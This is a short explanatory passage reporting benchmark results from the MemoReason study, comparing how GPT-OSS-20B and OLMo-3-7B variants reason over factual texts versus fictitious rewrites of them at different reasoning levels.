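*MemoReason* (2026) compared reasoning about factual texts with reasoning about fictitious versions of them. A model that relied only on the text should do equally well on both. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B, which lets the user set how much it reasons:

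| Reasoning effort | Accuracy on factual texts | Accuracy on fictitious texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 points |
| Medium | 94.3% | 89.9% | 4.4 points |
| High | 92.7% | 88.3% | 4.4 points |

More reasoning improved accuracy at first but did not close the gap between factual and fictitious texts, and the small changes in that gap could have been due to chance. In another comparison, a version of OLMo-3-7B trained to reason step by step scored 15 points higher on factual texts and 12.6 points higher on fictitious ones than a version without that training. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, which may use long reasoning more effectively to check a text against stored facts.
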